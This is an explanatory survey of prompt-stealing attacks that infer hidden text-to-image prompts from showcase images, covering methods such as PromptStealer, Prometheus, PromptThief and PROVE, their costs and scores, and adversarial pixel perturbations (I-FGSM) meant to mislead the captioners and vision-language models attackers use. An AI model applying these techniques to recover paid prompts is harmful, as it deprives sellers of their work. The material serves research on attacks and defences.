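# Prompt recovery from AI-generated images and the perturbations meant to prevent it

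## Showcase images, hidden prompts and protective perturbations

Prompt recovery, also called prompt stealing or prompt inversion, is the inference of a text prompt from an image that a text-to-image model produced. It has commercial consequences because some people sell prompts. A seller keeps the prompt hidden and publishes a showcase image made with it to attract buyers. An attacker uses that image to infer the original wording, or other wording that gives equally good pictures. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, lists prompt stealing among eleven major types of attack on AI systems. One proposed defense is a protective perturbation, a change made to the showcase image before publication that is too small for a buyer to notice but is intended to cause errors in the models an attacker uses to analyze it.

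### From prompt to image

Most current text-to-image systems, including Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models. In training, a diffusion model learns to predict the random noise mixed into pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise, which looks like television static, predicts the noise, removes a little of it, and repeats. In *The Prompt Stealing Fallacy*, Deng, Li and colleagues ran 50 of these steps for each image.

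The prompt guides every step. A text encoder, usually from a model called CLIP, turns the words into vectors (lists of numbers). A mechanism called cross-attention then gives each region of the emerging picture a weight for each word and updates the region with the word vectors in proportion to those weights. A region with a high weight for "koala" starts to look like fur or ears.

A random number called the seed determines the starting noise, and a different seed usually gives a different picture. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office describes asking Google's Gemini for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, in a setting with highly detailed wood. The image included the cat and pipe but not the wood. The model also added many details the prompt hadn't specified, including an out-of-place human hand holding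 the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a much different cat.

Different prompts can produce much the same image, just as one prompt can produce many images. "Highly detailed" and "intricate" have much the same effect on an image, and a phrase that didn't affect the image can't be recovered from it. An attacker therefore cannot count on finding the exact words, but for most purposes any wording that gives the same look will do.

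### Subject and modifiers

A typical image prompt names the subject of the image and adds modifiers, which are phrases that set style, medium, lighting, artist or quality. The following example, from the *Prompt Submission Guidelines* of PromptBase, a large prompt marketplace, produces small three-dimensional icons.

| Phrase | Part | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| Very tiny koala that looks like the iOS emoji and has the same colors | subject | the thing depicted |
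| 3D clay render | modifier | medium |
| 4k UHD | modifier | quality |
| white background | modifier | setting |
| isometric top down left view | modifier | viewpoint |
| diffuse lighting | modifier | lighting |
| zoomed out very far | modifier | framing |

The table splits the prompt at its commas and treats the first piece as the subject, following the rule in *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2023), the first study of the attack. The rule is rough, and here it includes the reference to emoji in the subject, although that reference is an instruction about style.

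Shen and colleagues applied the rule to 61,467 prompts from Lexica, a public gallery of Stable Diffusion images. The average prompt had 11 modifiers and was 237 characters long, including 56 for the subject. When they removed the modifiers from a prompt for an ornate treasure chest, Stable Diffusion produced a plain one. Artists' names affected the look especially strongly. Of 77,616 distinct modifiers, only 7,672 occurred more than ten times. This helps an attacker, because a fairly short list covers most of what people write.

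### What the marketplaces sell

Almost all the prompts PromptBase accepts are templates, with a slot in square brackets for the buyer to fill in. In the icon prompt, the slot replaces "koala". The buyer pays for the rest of the prompt, which keeps the style consistent when the subject changes. The buyer also gets a guide by the prompt's creator, a licence for commercial use, later updates and a refund if the prompt does not work as advertised. An attacker who recovers the wording gets none of these.

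Prompt prices are low. Shen and colleagues estimated that the 50 top sellers on PromptBase sold about 45,000 prompts in nine months for $186,525, or a little over $4 each. Deng and colleagues give an average listed price of $3.99. Some prompts cost more. *Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a neon portrait prompt at $15 on another marketplace, Promptrr.

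Sellers have to publish example images because buyers need to see what a prompt produces, but showing them the prompt itself would let them use it without buying it. PromptBase's reviewers run each submission to check that its results resemble the examples. They also reject listings whose examples are too similar, such as four sheep and five foxes for a prompt that promises watercolour animals in general. This rule helps buyers, but it also gives an attacker several images of different subjects in the same style. Shen and colleagues found that their attack improved when they gave it more than one image from the same prompt.

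Sellers have limited legal protection. The U.S. Copyright Office accepts that a sufficiently creative prompt may itself be copyrightable, but it regards prompts as essentially instructions that convey unprotectible ideas. It also holds that prompting alone does not make the user the author of the resulting image.

### What the attacker wants and can afford

Deng and colleagues give the attacker three aims. The recovered prompt should keep the meaning of the original and closely reproduce the showcase image. It should also keep the style when the attacker puts in a new subject, because buyers pay for that reusability. Finally, the attack should cost less than the prompt, since otherwise a rational attacker would buy it.

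Deng and colleagues express the last aim as a query budget. Midjourney's standard plan costs $30 a month and includes 15 hours of fast processing, enough for 900 images at one minute each. A slower mode has no monthly limit and, running continuously at ten minutes an image, adds 4,320. The 5,220 images therefore cost about $0.0057 each, which the researchers round to $0.006 a query. At that rate, $3.99 pays for at most 665 queries.

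The figure favors the attacker in one respect, since it assumes the subscription is in constant use. If only the fast images are counted, a query costs about 3.3 cents and the budget falls to 119 queries. Cheaper prompts also reduce the budget. In February 2026, PromptBase (2026) announced a subscription that allows ten downloads a month for $14 or $19, depending on how the buyer pays. It covers only prompts whose sellers have not opted out. A subscriber who uses all ten downloads pays $1.40 or $1.90 per prompt, enough for 233 or 316 queries at Deng and colleagues' rate.

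All of this applies to an attacker who pays for each image. Zhao and colleagues instead assume that the attacker tests candidate prompts on a proxy model, a free image generator running on the attacker's own computer, and they set the cost of queries at zero. The attacker still pays for hardware and electricity, but the price of a prompt no longer firmly limits the number of attempts. The drawback is that the proxy may render a prompt differently from the model that made the showcase image.

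### What the seller can change

In Deng and colleagues' account, the defender is an individual seller who has the prompt and the image and may alter both before uploading them, provided that people see no difference in the picture. The seller cannot control the attacker's software or number of attempts, and cannot recall downloaded copies.

Marketplace rules narrow the choice further. PromptBase wants buyers to see raw output, so it declines a listing if it suspects any edit to the example images, such as cropping, filters or added text. For some models, it also requires a link to the original generation, which must match the uploaded image. Read literally, these rules also prohibit invisible perturbations, although a reviewer might well miss one. To rely on perturbations, a seller would need the marketplace to permit them or, better, to apply them itself after review.

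In April 2023, PromptBase introduced a cruder form of protection, an editor that lets sellers put watermarks on their images. Its announcement, *Watermark Editor* (2023), described image-to-prompt tools as often inaccurate but good enough to give someone copying a prompt a starting point.

### Models that read images

CLIP has two neural networks, one for images and one for text, that map their inputs into the same vector space. They learn from a large collection of captioned images to place each image near its own caption and far from the others. Comparing the directions of two vectors then shows how well a phrase fits an image. An attacker can therefore rank thousands of candidate modifiers against a showcase image without generating any images. CLIP is weaker on style than on objects, which Deng and colleagues attribute to training captions that mostly describe tangible things.

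A captioner writes a sentence describing an image. BLIP, the captioner that appears most often in this literature, encodes the image as vectors and then generates words one at a time, each based on the image and the preceding words. Captioners describe the general subject well but the specifics poorly. Zhao and colleagues gave BLIP an image whose prompt described Black Panther leaping across city rooftops, and it returned a caption about a hero in an all-black costume flying over a city. Nothing in that caption would lead an image generator to draw the same character.

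Vision-language models are language models that also take images as input. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and the language model processes these together with the user's text. GPT-4o is a commercial example and LLaVA an open one. Without training a special tool, a user can ask such a model about the lighting or the likely medium, or ask for a prompt that would recreate the picture. LLaVA's image encoder comes from CLIP, so a perturbation aimed at CLIP may also affect models built on it.

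### How a perturbation works

Every attack begins with a calculation on pixel values. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels is a list of 786,432 numbers, three per pixel, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the calculation is smooth almost everywhere, the defender can work out how each number affects the result.

The defender starts by choosing a loss, a single number that measures how badly the model reads the image. It might be low when a captioner gives high probability to the true subject and high when it does not. The next ingredient is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For every pixel value, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose slightly. Software computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network. (Training a network uses the same procedure, except that there the pixels stay fixed and the network's weights change.)

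The defender then moves every pixel value by the same small amount, α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. Finally the defender clips the result, which means pulling back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original or has left the range from 0 to 1. The limit ε is the perturbation budget. Repeating the cycle gives the iterative fast gradient sign method, I-FGSM for short, also known as the basic iterative method or BIM:

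x(t+1) = clip[ x(t) + α · sign( ∇ₓL(x(t)) ) ], with x(0) = the original image

Here x(t) is the image after t steps, L is the loss and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixels. To steer the model towards a chosen wrong description instead, the defender uses a loss that measures the distance from that description and changes the plus sign to a minus.

A toy case with three pixel values shows one step. Suppose the loss is L = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.1x₃, so the gradient is (3, −2, 0.1), with α = 0.01 and ε = 0.03.

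| Original value | Gradient | After the step | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | +3.0 | 0.510 | 0.510 |
| 0.200 | −2.0 | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| 0.995 | +0.1 | 1.005 | 1.000 |

The loss rises from about 1.20 to 1.25. All three values moved by the same α before clipping, although their gradients differ thirtyfold, because the method uses only the gradient's sign. After two more steps the first value is 0.530 and the second is 0.170. Both have then reached the limit of the budget, and a fourth step would change nothing. One large step would have worked as well as three small ones in this toy case, but in a real network the gradient shifts as the image changes, so the method recomputes it at each step.

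An ε of 0.03 equals roughly 8 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. A change this small can matter because it affects so many values at once. If the loss had a gradient of magnitude 0.001 for each of the 786,432 values and stayed linear, moving every value by 0.03 in the direction that increases the loss would raise it by almost 24. Random noise of the same strength has far less effect because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel.

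ε in this sense limits the largest change to any single value, which mathematicians write as the L∞ norm of the difference between the two images. Deng and colleagues define their budget so that it also allows the L2 norm, a limit on the overall size of the change. Two budgets with the same number but different norms are not comparable.

### What the defender knows about the attacker

The gradient is specific to one model, so the defender needs that model's weights to compute it exactly. A defence that relies on this access is a white-box defence. Deng and colleagues define the white-box case as one in which the defender fully knows the attacker's method and model. In their black-box case, the defender knows neither and can use only public material, such as collections of prompts, which show how common each modifier is.

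Real sellers are close to the black-box case. They can still compute a perturbation on a model they have, such as an open captioner, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works against the attacker's model. Transfer is plausible when the two models share an encoder or were trained on similar data, and less so when they have little in common.

An attacker who knows about the protection can change the attack to deal with it. This is called an adaptive attack. For example, the attacker can blur or compress the showcase image before reading it, or train the reading model on protected images until the perturbation stops working. Timing also favours the attacker, because the seller has to choose a perturbation before publishing, while the attacker can try several models on the same file and come back when a better one appears.

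## How the attacks read an image

A perturbation can directly affect only the networks that take the showcase image as input. Many attacks test candidate prompts with image generators, but these take text as input, so the perturbation doesn't directly affect them. The effect a perturbation could have on an attack therefore depends on which networks process the showcase and how the attacker uses their output.

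Zhao and colleagues ran six methods on the same picture, generated from the prompt "Two Mickey Mice are talking in a concert hall; sculpture, hyperrealistic". BLIP returned "Two figurines are positioned to Mickey Mouse", which includes the character and the sculpture but not the hall, the conversation or the style. GPT-4o, asked for a description, produced a longer text about "cartoon characters resembling anthropomorphic mice" on the stage of a grand theatre. The text included the black outfits and the rows of empty seats but didn't mention Mickey Mouse or sculpture, so an image generator given it would probably draw two cartoon mice.

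### Captions with modifiers added

CLIP Interrogator, a free tool from 2022, starts with a BLIP caption and adds modifiers from a long list. The list has five categories: artist, medium, movement, trending (mostly the names of art websites) and flavor, which covers everything else, such as "highly detailed". As Shen and colleagues describe it, the tool uses CLIP to score combinations of modifiers against the image until the score stops rising. The image therefore passes through two networks, BLIP to describe the subject and CLIP's image encoder to choose the modifiers.

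On the Mickey Mouse picture, CLIP Interrogator identified two statues in a large room but added "3 d cartoon" and several phrases about Pixar and Disney. CLIP probably places Disney phrases close to any picture of the character, even one of a hyperrealistic sculpture. Zhao and colleagues attribute the error to the tool's scoring each modifier separately. Shen and colleagues describe the tool differently, but it has several modes and the two teams may have used different ones. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, the tool added "looks like alison brie" to a prompt that did not mention the actress, and the faces in three of the four resulting pictures looked more like hers.

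PromptStealer, the attack that Shen and colleagues introduced, replaces the matching step with training. It has two modules, and both take the showcase image as input:

- The subject generator is a BLIP model that the researchers trained further on Lexica images and the subjects of their prompts. The extra training is meant to make its wording more specific than an ordinary captioner's.
- The modifier detector is a classifier with one label for each of the 7,672 commoner modifiers in the Lexica data. It gives every label a score between 0 and 1, and the attack keeps those above 0.6.

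The attack then joins the subject and modifiers with commas. On held-out Lexica images, PromptStealer reached an image similarity of 0.80, against 0.77 for CLIP Interrogator and 0.65 for BLIP alone. Image similarity compares the CLIP vectors of the target image and of images made with the recovered prompt, with a maximum of 1. PromptStealer's lead over CLIP Interrogator was larger in the wording of the prompts, with a text similarity of 0.70 against 0.52. People who compared the images for ten targets rated PromptStealer 4.45 out of 5 and CLIP Interrogator 2.95.

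PromptStealer's advantage shrank on ten prompts from marketplaces. Its image similarity was 0.83, the same as for a captioner trained on the Lexica data without a separate classifier, although people still rated PromptStealer higher, by 4.05 to 3.35.

For the Mickey Mouse picture, PromptStealer returned "Mickey Mouse in a movie theater" and nine modifiers, including "artstation", "octane render" and "unreal engine 5". None of the nine was in the original prompt, but all are typical of Lexica, where "artstation" occurs about three times for every four prompts. A classifier trained on such data can score well by predicting the most common modifiers for almost any image. No perturbation can keep these modifiers secret, because an attacker could guess them without looking at the picture. Deng and colleagues therefore exclude the most frequent tenth of modifiers from the set their defence protects.

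PromptStealer is otherwise a convenient target for a defender, because its classifier processes the image once and has a fixed list of outputs. A defender with the weights can compute directly which pixel changes lower the score of a given modifier. Misleading the subject generator is less useful, because a perturbation that buyers cannot notice will not stop a human attacker from seeing what the picture shows and correcting the subject by hand. Shen and colleagues made such corrections when the generator was wrong, changing "a young man" to "jughead jones" in one case and a Maltese terrier to a Havanese in another. The seller has more to gain by hiding the modifiers, which are harder to name by eye.

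### Gradients through an open model

An attacker can use gradients too, to change a prompt while the image and the model stay fixed. A prompt consists of separate words, which can't be adjusted in small steps along a gradient, so the attacker adjusts the vectors that represent words inside the model. Researchers call the resulting vectors a soft prompt, and any text the attacker converts them into a hard prompt.

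PEZ, short for "Hard Prompts Made Easy", looks for a hard prompt whose CLIP text vector lies close to the CLIP vector of the showcase. It repeatedly adjusts the word vectors, replaces them with the nearest entries in the vocabulary, and uses the gradient at those entries for the next adjustment. CLIP's image encoder is the only network that processes the showcase.

Textual inversion and PH2P use the diffusion model itself. The model's own image encoder first compresses the showcase into a smaller array of numbers. The attacker adds known noise to this array and asks the model to predict the noise with the help of a candidate prompt. The loss is the error in that prediction, which Liu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write in the form used to train such models:

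L(p) = ‖ ε − ε_θ( xₜ, t, ψ(p) ) ‖²

Here ε is the added noise, xₜ is the noisy array at step t, ψ(p) is the set of vectors for prompt p, and ε_θ is the network's prediction. A prompt that fits the picture makes the prediction more accurate. Textual inversion lowers the loss by adjusting the vector of one invented word, so its result is a soft prompt. PH2P searches for real words but converts vectors to vocabulary words only later in the process.

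The hard prompts these methods produce are rarely readable. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) gives "horse cat 8k!!" as an example of PEZ's output. For the Mickey Mouse picture, PH2P returned a string that begins "minion minion bunny dnd" and ends with "monument". In Zhao and colleagues' tests, none of PH2P's prompts was close enough in meaning to the original to count as a success.

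Deng and colleagues attribute the failure to the way PEZ and PH2P first look for a good vector and then for words near it. Words whose vectors lie close to a good one may not have the same effect on an image. The random starting noise adds to the problem, because the attacker does not know which noise produced the showcase and so cannot isolate the effect of the prompt.

Textual inversion avoids the conversion and reproduces style well, but the attacker needs the image generator's weights, which rules out closed services such as Midjourney. The learned vector is also tied to the model that produced it. Deng and colleagues put the cost at more than $12 per image, about three times the average listed price of a prompt. A perturbation against textual inversion or PH2P would have to disturb the diffusion model's image encoder or its noise predictor. One computed on CLIP alone might not affect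 either.

### How much the early attacks add

Deng and colleagues compared these attacks with tools that anyone can use without special training. The scores below are for Lexica images and Stable Diffusion 1.4. Style similarity is measured with a network trained to respond more to colour, texture and artistic style than to content.

| Method | Image similarity | Style similarity | Text similarity |
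|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| PromptStealer | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| PEZ | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| PH2P | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Textual inversion | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.20 |

In statistical tests on 1,000 Lexica images, only textual inversion did significantly better than the best ready-made tool, and its clear lead was in style. PromptStealer recovered more of the wording than CLIP Interrogator but did not produce closer images, so most of the extra words must have had little effect on the picture. PromptStealer did much better than BLIP alone, so the occasional claim that it failed to beat plain captioning is true only if captioning includes CLIP Interrogator and GPT-4o.

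This result is less favourable to PromptStealer than the original study, in which PromptStealer scored 0.03 higher than CLIP Interrogator in image similarity. A difference that small can easily reverse with another sample of images. The human ratings showed a much larger gap but covered only ten targets.

Deng and colleagues blame the information lost in converting the image to a vector and then to text, and the lack of any check on what the generator produces from that text. An attack may find a phrase that describes the picture accurately without checking whether the phrase makes the generator draw something similar.

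More capable general models have since narrowed the gap with methods built for prompt recovery. In *PromptEvolver*, Buchnick, Shamsian and colleagues (2026) asked the vision-language model Qwen3-VL for 60 different prompts for each image, generated pictures from all of them and kept the prompt with the best score. This simple procedure matched or beat PEZ, CLIP Interrogator and two newer methods on most measures across five sets of images. On Lexica images, CLIP Interrogator was slightly ahead in CLIP similarity, at 0.79 to 0.77. The comparison is not entirely even, because the new procedure used a recent generator and the older methods were built around different ones.

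### Search with a generator in the loop

Prometheus, the attack by Zhao and colleagues, adds the missing check. It trains no model and has three steps.

The first step collects candidate modifiers. BLIP writes 400 captions of the showcase, with its word choices made more random so that details missing from one caption may appear in another. A grammar tool extracts noun phrases, such as "red car", and prepositional phrases, such as "during a sunset". Zhao and colleagues call these dynamic modifiers because they differ from image to image. Static modifiers come from a fixed list of phrases in existing prompts. The static list alone covered 77.8% of the modifiers in the original prompts, and adding the dynamic ones raised this to 95.8%.

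The second step ranks the candidates with CLIP. Instead of comparing each modifier with the image on its own, Prometheus measures how much the modifier improves a base prompt, which at first is just a caption:

score(m) = cos( T(b + m), I(s) ) − cos( T(b), I(s) )

Here s is the showcase, b is the base prompt, m is the modifier, T and I are CLIP's text and image encoders, and cos is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Suppose the caption "a hero in all black costume" has a cosine of 0.25 with the showcase, and adding "Black Panther" raises it to 0.29, so the modifier scores 0.04. If "highly detailed" raises the cosine only to 0.255, it scores 0.005 and ranks lower. Zhao and colleagues tested whether such CLIP scores correlate with closeness to the true prompt and found a correlation of 0.65 for modifiers in context and 0.37 for modifiers on their own.

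The third step tests the ranked modifiers on a proxy model. Prometheus adds one modifier to the prompt, generates an image and compares it with the showcase. It keeps the modifier only if the similarity rises by more than 0.005. The comparison combines CLIP similarity with LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look to people. By default the attack makes 200 queries, a fifth of them for dynamic modifiers and the rest for static ones.

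For the Mickey Mouse picture, Prometheus recovered "Two Mickey Mice are talking on stage", followed by several phrases that include "auditorium", "Mickey Mouse statue" and "hyper realism". Together, these cover nearly everything in the original in some form. Zhao and colleagues chose the example to present their own attack, so it may make Prometheus look better than it is, but Prometheus also did well on average. On 24 images from prompt marketplaces, between 54.2% and 62.5% of its recovered prompts passed a threshold for text similarity, depending on the proxy model, compared with 35.4% to 37.5% for the best earlier attack. Image similarity was about 0.90, compared with about 0.85 for GPT-4o. The marketplace images came from Midjourney, DALL·E, Leonardo.ai and Stable Diffusion, so the attack worked even though the proxy was often a different generator from the one that made the image.

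Prometheus processes the showcase with three networks: BLIP, CLIP's image encoder and the network behind LPIPS. The proxy model does not process the showcase, but its usefulness depends on these networks. If a perturbation moved the showcase's CLIP vector towards the wrong style, the attack would prefer proxy images in that style, and the feedback would reinforce the error. Generator feedback therefore protects an attack against perturbations only to the extent that the network comparing the images still works. The 400 captions pose a separate difficulty for the defender, since a correct phrase need only appear in one of them to become a candidate.

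*PROMPTMINER* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack that needs no database of existing prompts. The attack's first phase adapts a captioner to the showcase by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that receive a high reward. Training changes only a small network added just before the layer that chooses the next word, and leaves the captioner itself fixed.

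The main reward is the CLIP similarity between the showcase and an image generated from the finished prompt. Since that reward gives no guidance on individual words, PromptMiner also compares the unfinished prompt with the showcase after each word and rewards an increase in CLIP similarity. Li and colleagues designed this extra reward to speed up learning without changing which prompt is best.

The first phase mainly recovers the subject. In the second phase, a small vision-language model takes the showcase as input and rewrites the prompt, for example by rephrasing the subject, adding lighting details or changing the medium. A generator makes an image from each new prompt, CLIP scores the image, and the model rewrites the best prompts again. The recommended number of queries is about 100 for each phase.

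On Lexica prompts, PromptMiner's image similarity ranged from 0.875 to 0.921 across four generators, while the best competing method for each generator scored between 0.840 and 0.866. On 50 images whose generators Li and colleagues treated as unknown, PromptMiner scored 0.863 and CLIP Interrogator scored 0.803.

Mallick, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026), in *PROVE*, object that PromptMiner optimises the same CLIP similarity that its evaluation reports, and that the same generator draws both the target and the reconstruction. The test with unknown generators addresses the second objection but not the first. In that test, PromptMiner barely led on measures it did not optimise. Its LPIPS was 0.622 against 0.627 for the best competitor (lower is better), and its text similarity was 0.545 against 0.544. The attack is good at raising the CLIP score, but there is much weaker evidence that its prompts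 are better in other ways.

PromptEvolver, a newer search by Buchnick and colleagues, uses a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, throughout. The model first writes ten prompts from the showcase. The attack then repeatedly picks two of the better prompts and has the model combine them, with the showcase again as input, and occasionally has it make a few corrections. A generator produces three images from each new prompt, and the attack keeps only the ten best prompts after each of five rounds. It tests about 60 prompts in total, the same number as the simple procedure of having the model write all 60 at once.

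The search improved the automatic scores, raising CLIP similarity on Lexica images from 0.77 to 0.82, but people preferred PromptEvolver's picture to the simple procedure's in only 521 of 956 comparisons (54%). The attack's strength seems to come more from the vision-language model and a few dozen attempts than from the search method. The attacker can also choose any similarity measure, and Buchnick and colleagues obtained good results with four. A defender who misleads one measure therefore can't be sure the attacker will use it.

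### Training a vision-language model to write prompts

PromptThief, the attack by Deng and colleagues, moves most of the work into training so that it needs fewer queries for each image. It starts from a vision-language model of the LLaVA family. First, the researchers train the model on Lexica images to write the prompt behind each one. They then use reinforcement learning: the model writes a group of prompts for the same image, and a formula compares each with the true prompt:

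r = 0.5 · STS + 0.5 · J

STS is the similarity of the two prompts' CLIP text vectors. J is the prompts' Jaccard similarity, the number of different words they share divided by the number of different words across both. Deng and colleagues found that STS alone made training unstable, because small changes in wording did not always change it in a consistent direction. Training makes prompts that score above their group's average more likely and the others less likely. Neither part of the reward requires an image, so this stage does not query a generator.

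When the attacker applies PromptThief to a showcase, the trained model produces ten outputs, each with a subject and a set of modifiers. The attack uses the target generator to make an image for each proposed subject and keeps the subject whose image is closest to the showcase in style. It automatically accepts modifiers that appear in more than half of the outputs, then tests the others one at a time, starting with the most frequent, until the prompt reaches 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), the limit of CLIP's text encoder.

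This takes 30 to 67 queries and costs about $0.27 per image, well below the average price of a prompt. Training adds a one-time cost of about $357. At $3.99 per prompt, buying would cost as much as the attack after roughly 96 prompts, so the attack saves money for someone who wants many prompts or who obtains a model someone else has trained.

On Lexica images, PromptThief reached an image similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.77 for CLIP Interrogator. It matched textual inversion's style similarity of 0.63 without access to the generator's weights. For marketplace prompts with DALL·E, PromptThief scored 0.89 for image similarity and 0.70 for style similarity, compared with 0.81 and 0.53 for CLIP Interrogator. Its prompts also kept more of their style than PromptStealer's when the researchers substituted a new subject. PromptThief's style similarity fell from 0.63 to between 0.51 and 0.53,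 while PromptStealer's fell from 0.46 to 0.27 or less.

Both the training and the final search contributed to PromptThief's accuracy. Image similarity was 0.79 without the search and 0.78 without the training. PromptThief had the most trouble with realistic photographs, where it often replaced a detailed description of the light with "cinematic lighting" and left out background objects such as a bookshelf. Image similarity also fell, to about 0.80, when the attacker used Stable Diffusion for an image made with DALL·E, or the reverse.

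The vision-language model and the style network both process the showcase, which the style network compares with the generated pictures. The vision-language model is the more important target, since modifiers it repeats in most outputs enter the prompt untested. To keep such a modifier out, a perturbation would have to make it rare in the model's outputs. Even then, if the modifier still appeared occasionally, the search could pick it up again unless the perturbation also misled the style network.

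### Checking claims region by region

PROVE, the attack by Mallick and colleagues, uses neither training nor a generator. It builds a prompt from statements about parts of the image and tries to remove any statements the image does not support.

PROVE first uses the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL to caption the image and list the visible objects. The object detector OWLv2 then searches for each listed object and draws a box around it. PROVE cuts out each box with a small margin, and Qwen2.5-VL describes the cut-out region. Fixed rules split the description into short claims, such as a colour or a material.

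CLIP then tests each claim against its region. The evidence score compares the claim with the bare name of the object:

E(c; x, ℓ) = sim( I(x), T(A(c, ℓ)) ) − sim( I(x), T(ℓ) )

Here x is the region, ℓ is the object's label and c is the claim. The function A adds the label to the claim where necessary, so that "wet" becomes "wet dog", and sim is the similarity of the CLIP vectors. PROVE keeps the claim if E is at least −0.03. The threshold is negative because CLIP responds mainly to the name of an object, and longer descriptions tend to score lower even when they are true. If "dog" scores 0.26 for a region, PROVE would keep "wet dog" at 0.24, a difference of −0.02, but drop "dog with a red collar" at 0.21, a difference of −0.05. If no claim about an object passes, PROVE keeps only the label.

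The attack counts the objects and calculates their positions from the boxes. It skips the CLIP test for these details because CLIP is poor at counting and spatial relations. Finally, it joins everything into a paragraph, which can be clumsy. For a generated picture of a doorway with warm light behind it, the recovered prompt included "It contains three hinges, two walls" along with a useful description of the light and the colours.

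Mallick and colleagues tested 100 images from each of three collections. Two of these, MS-COCO and Flickr30K, consist of real photographs, which have no original prompt. PROVE did best on these two. With the generator FLUX.1, it scored 0.660 on MS-COCO, compared with 0.578 for a plain description by a vision-language model. The scores come from DINO, an image network trained without captions, and higher is better.

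PROVE had no consistent lead on the Lexica images, which are closer to what prompt sellers publish. With FLUX.1, it scored 0.741 and PromptMiner scored 0.742. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, it scored 0.611, below the plain description at 0.627. PROVE is designed to leave out artists' names, which makes it less useful for stealing a style than for reproducing the content of a crowded scene.

PROVE does not use a generator, which could still help when the attacker does not know which model made the showcase. Mallick and colleagues tested this by generating the target with one model and the reconstruction with the other. PROVE scored about 0.64 in both directions, and PromptMiner scored 0.593 and 0.615. In the FLUX.1 results, PromptMiner's score was 0.149 lower than in the test with a single generator, and PROVE's was 0.096 lower. Because PROVE's score fell even though it never queries a generator,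 much of PromptMiner's drop probably comes from differences between the two generators' images, and only part from its adaptation to one of them.

A perturbation against PROVE has to deal with the vision-language model, the detector and CLIP. Misleading CLIP alone would mostly remove details, because the claims come from the vision-language model and the object labels remain when the claims fail. The perturbation also has to work both on the whole picture and on each part that the attacker may cut out and enlarge.

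### Several images, starting noise and video

Some attacks use all the example images in a marketplace listing, so protecting only one of them is not enough for the seller. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Prompt Template Stealing for Text-to-Image Models* (Zou, 2025) describes RLStealer, which uses GPT-4o to describe each image separately and then summarize the style they share. A small network trained by reinforcement learning chooses how to edit this summary, for example by keeping the common elements of two descriptions or changing the parts that differ. Its rewards compare the template and a generated picture with the examples. Zou reports results at least as good as those of EvoStealer, an earlier evolutionary search for templates, at less than 13% of the cost.

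Dualin, the 2026 method by Liu and colleagues, recovers the starting noise as well as a prompt. A vision-language model describes the content, CLIP selects tags for medium, style, lighting and quality, and a language model combines them into a prompt. The method then runs the diffusion process backwards from the showcase image to estimate the noise that would produce it. With the noise and the prompt, an attacker can keep the original layout while changing the subject or the style. Estimating the noise relies on the diffusion model's own image encoder and noise predictor, so a perturbation that hid the prompt might still leave the layout recoverable.

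*Demystifying Prompt Stealing Attacks against Synthetic Video* (2026) adapts captioning and prompt inversion to generated video and adds a method called V-PSA, which likewise estimates a starting point for the diffusion process.

Most of the attacks on still images process the showcase with CLIP's image encoder or a model built on it, so it is a natural target for a perturbation. But most of the newer attacks combine it with at least one other network, and the attacker can replace any of these networks.

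| Attack | Components that process the showcase | Feedback from a generator |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP Interrogator | BLIP; CLIP | No |
| PromptStealer | Retrained BLIP; modifier classifier | No |
| PEZ | CLIP | No |
| PH2P | Diffusion model's image encoder and noise predictor | Yes, through gradients |
| Textual inversion | Diffusion model's image encoder and noise predictor | Yes, through gradients |
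| Prometheus | BLIP; CLIP; LPIPS network | Yes, from a proxy model |
| PromptMiner | Captioner; CLIP; vision-language model | Yes, from the target model or a proxy |
| PromptEvolver | Vision-language model; a similarity network of the attacker's choice | Yes |
| PromptThief | Vision-language model; style network | Yes, 30 to 67 queries |
| PROVE | Vision-language model; object detector; CLIP | No |
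| RLStealer | GPT-4o; SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP | Yes, during training |
| Dualin | Vision-language model; CLIP; diffusion model's image encoder and noise predictor | No |

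## How attack success and protection are measured

Researchers can score a prompt-recovery attack by comparing the text it produces with the original prompt, or by giving that text to an image generator and comparing the resulting picture with the showcase image. To test a protection, they run the attack on altered showcase images and check whether the scores fall. They also need to measure how much the alteration changes the picture buyers see.

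### Comparing pictures

The usual measure is CLIP image similarity, the cosine of the angle between two pictures' CLIP vectors:

S(x, y) = I(x) · I(y) / ( ‖I(x)‖ ‖I(y)‖ )

Here x is the showcase, y is the picture made from the recovered prompt, and I is CLIP's image encoder. Identical pictures score 1, but unrelated pictures usually score well above 0. When Mallick and colleagues ran PH2P on MS-COCO photographs with the generator FLUX.1, the recovered prompts were mostly unreadable, yet the pictures made from them scored 0.410. DINO similarity, which uses an image network trained without captions, was only 0.033 for the same attack, so it makes a failed attack easier to recognise.

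LPIPS measures difference, so a lower score means a closer match. It passes both images through a recognition network and compares the network's internal responses position by position, with weights fitted to human judgements. This makes it sensitive to layout, which depends partly on the random seed, so even the original prompt can get a poor score when run with a new seed.

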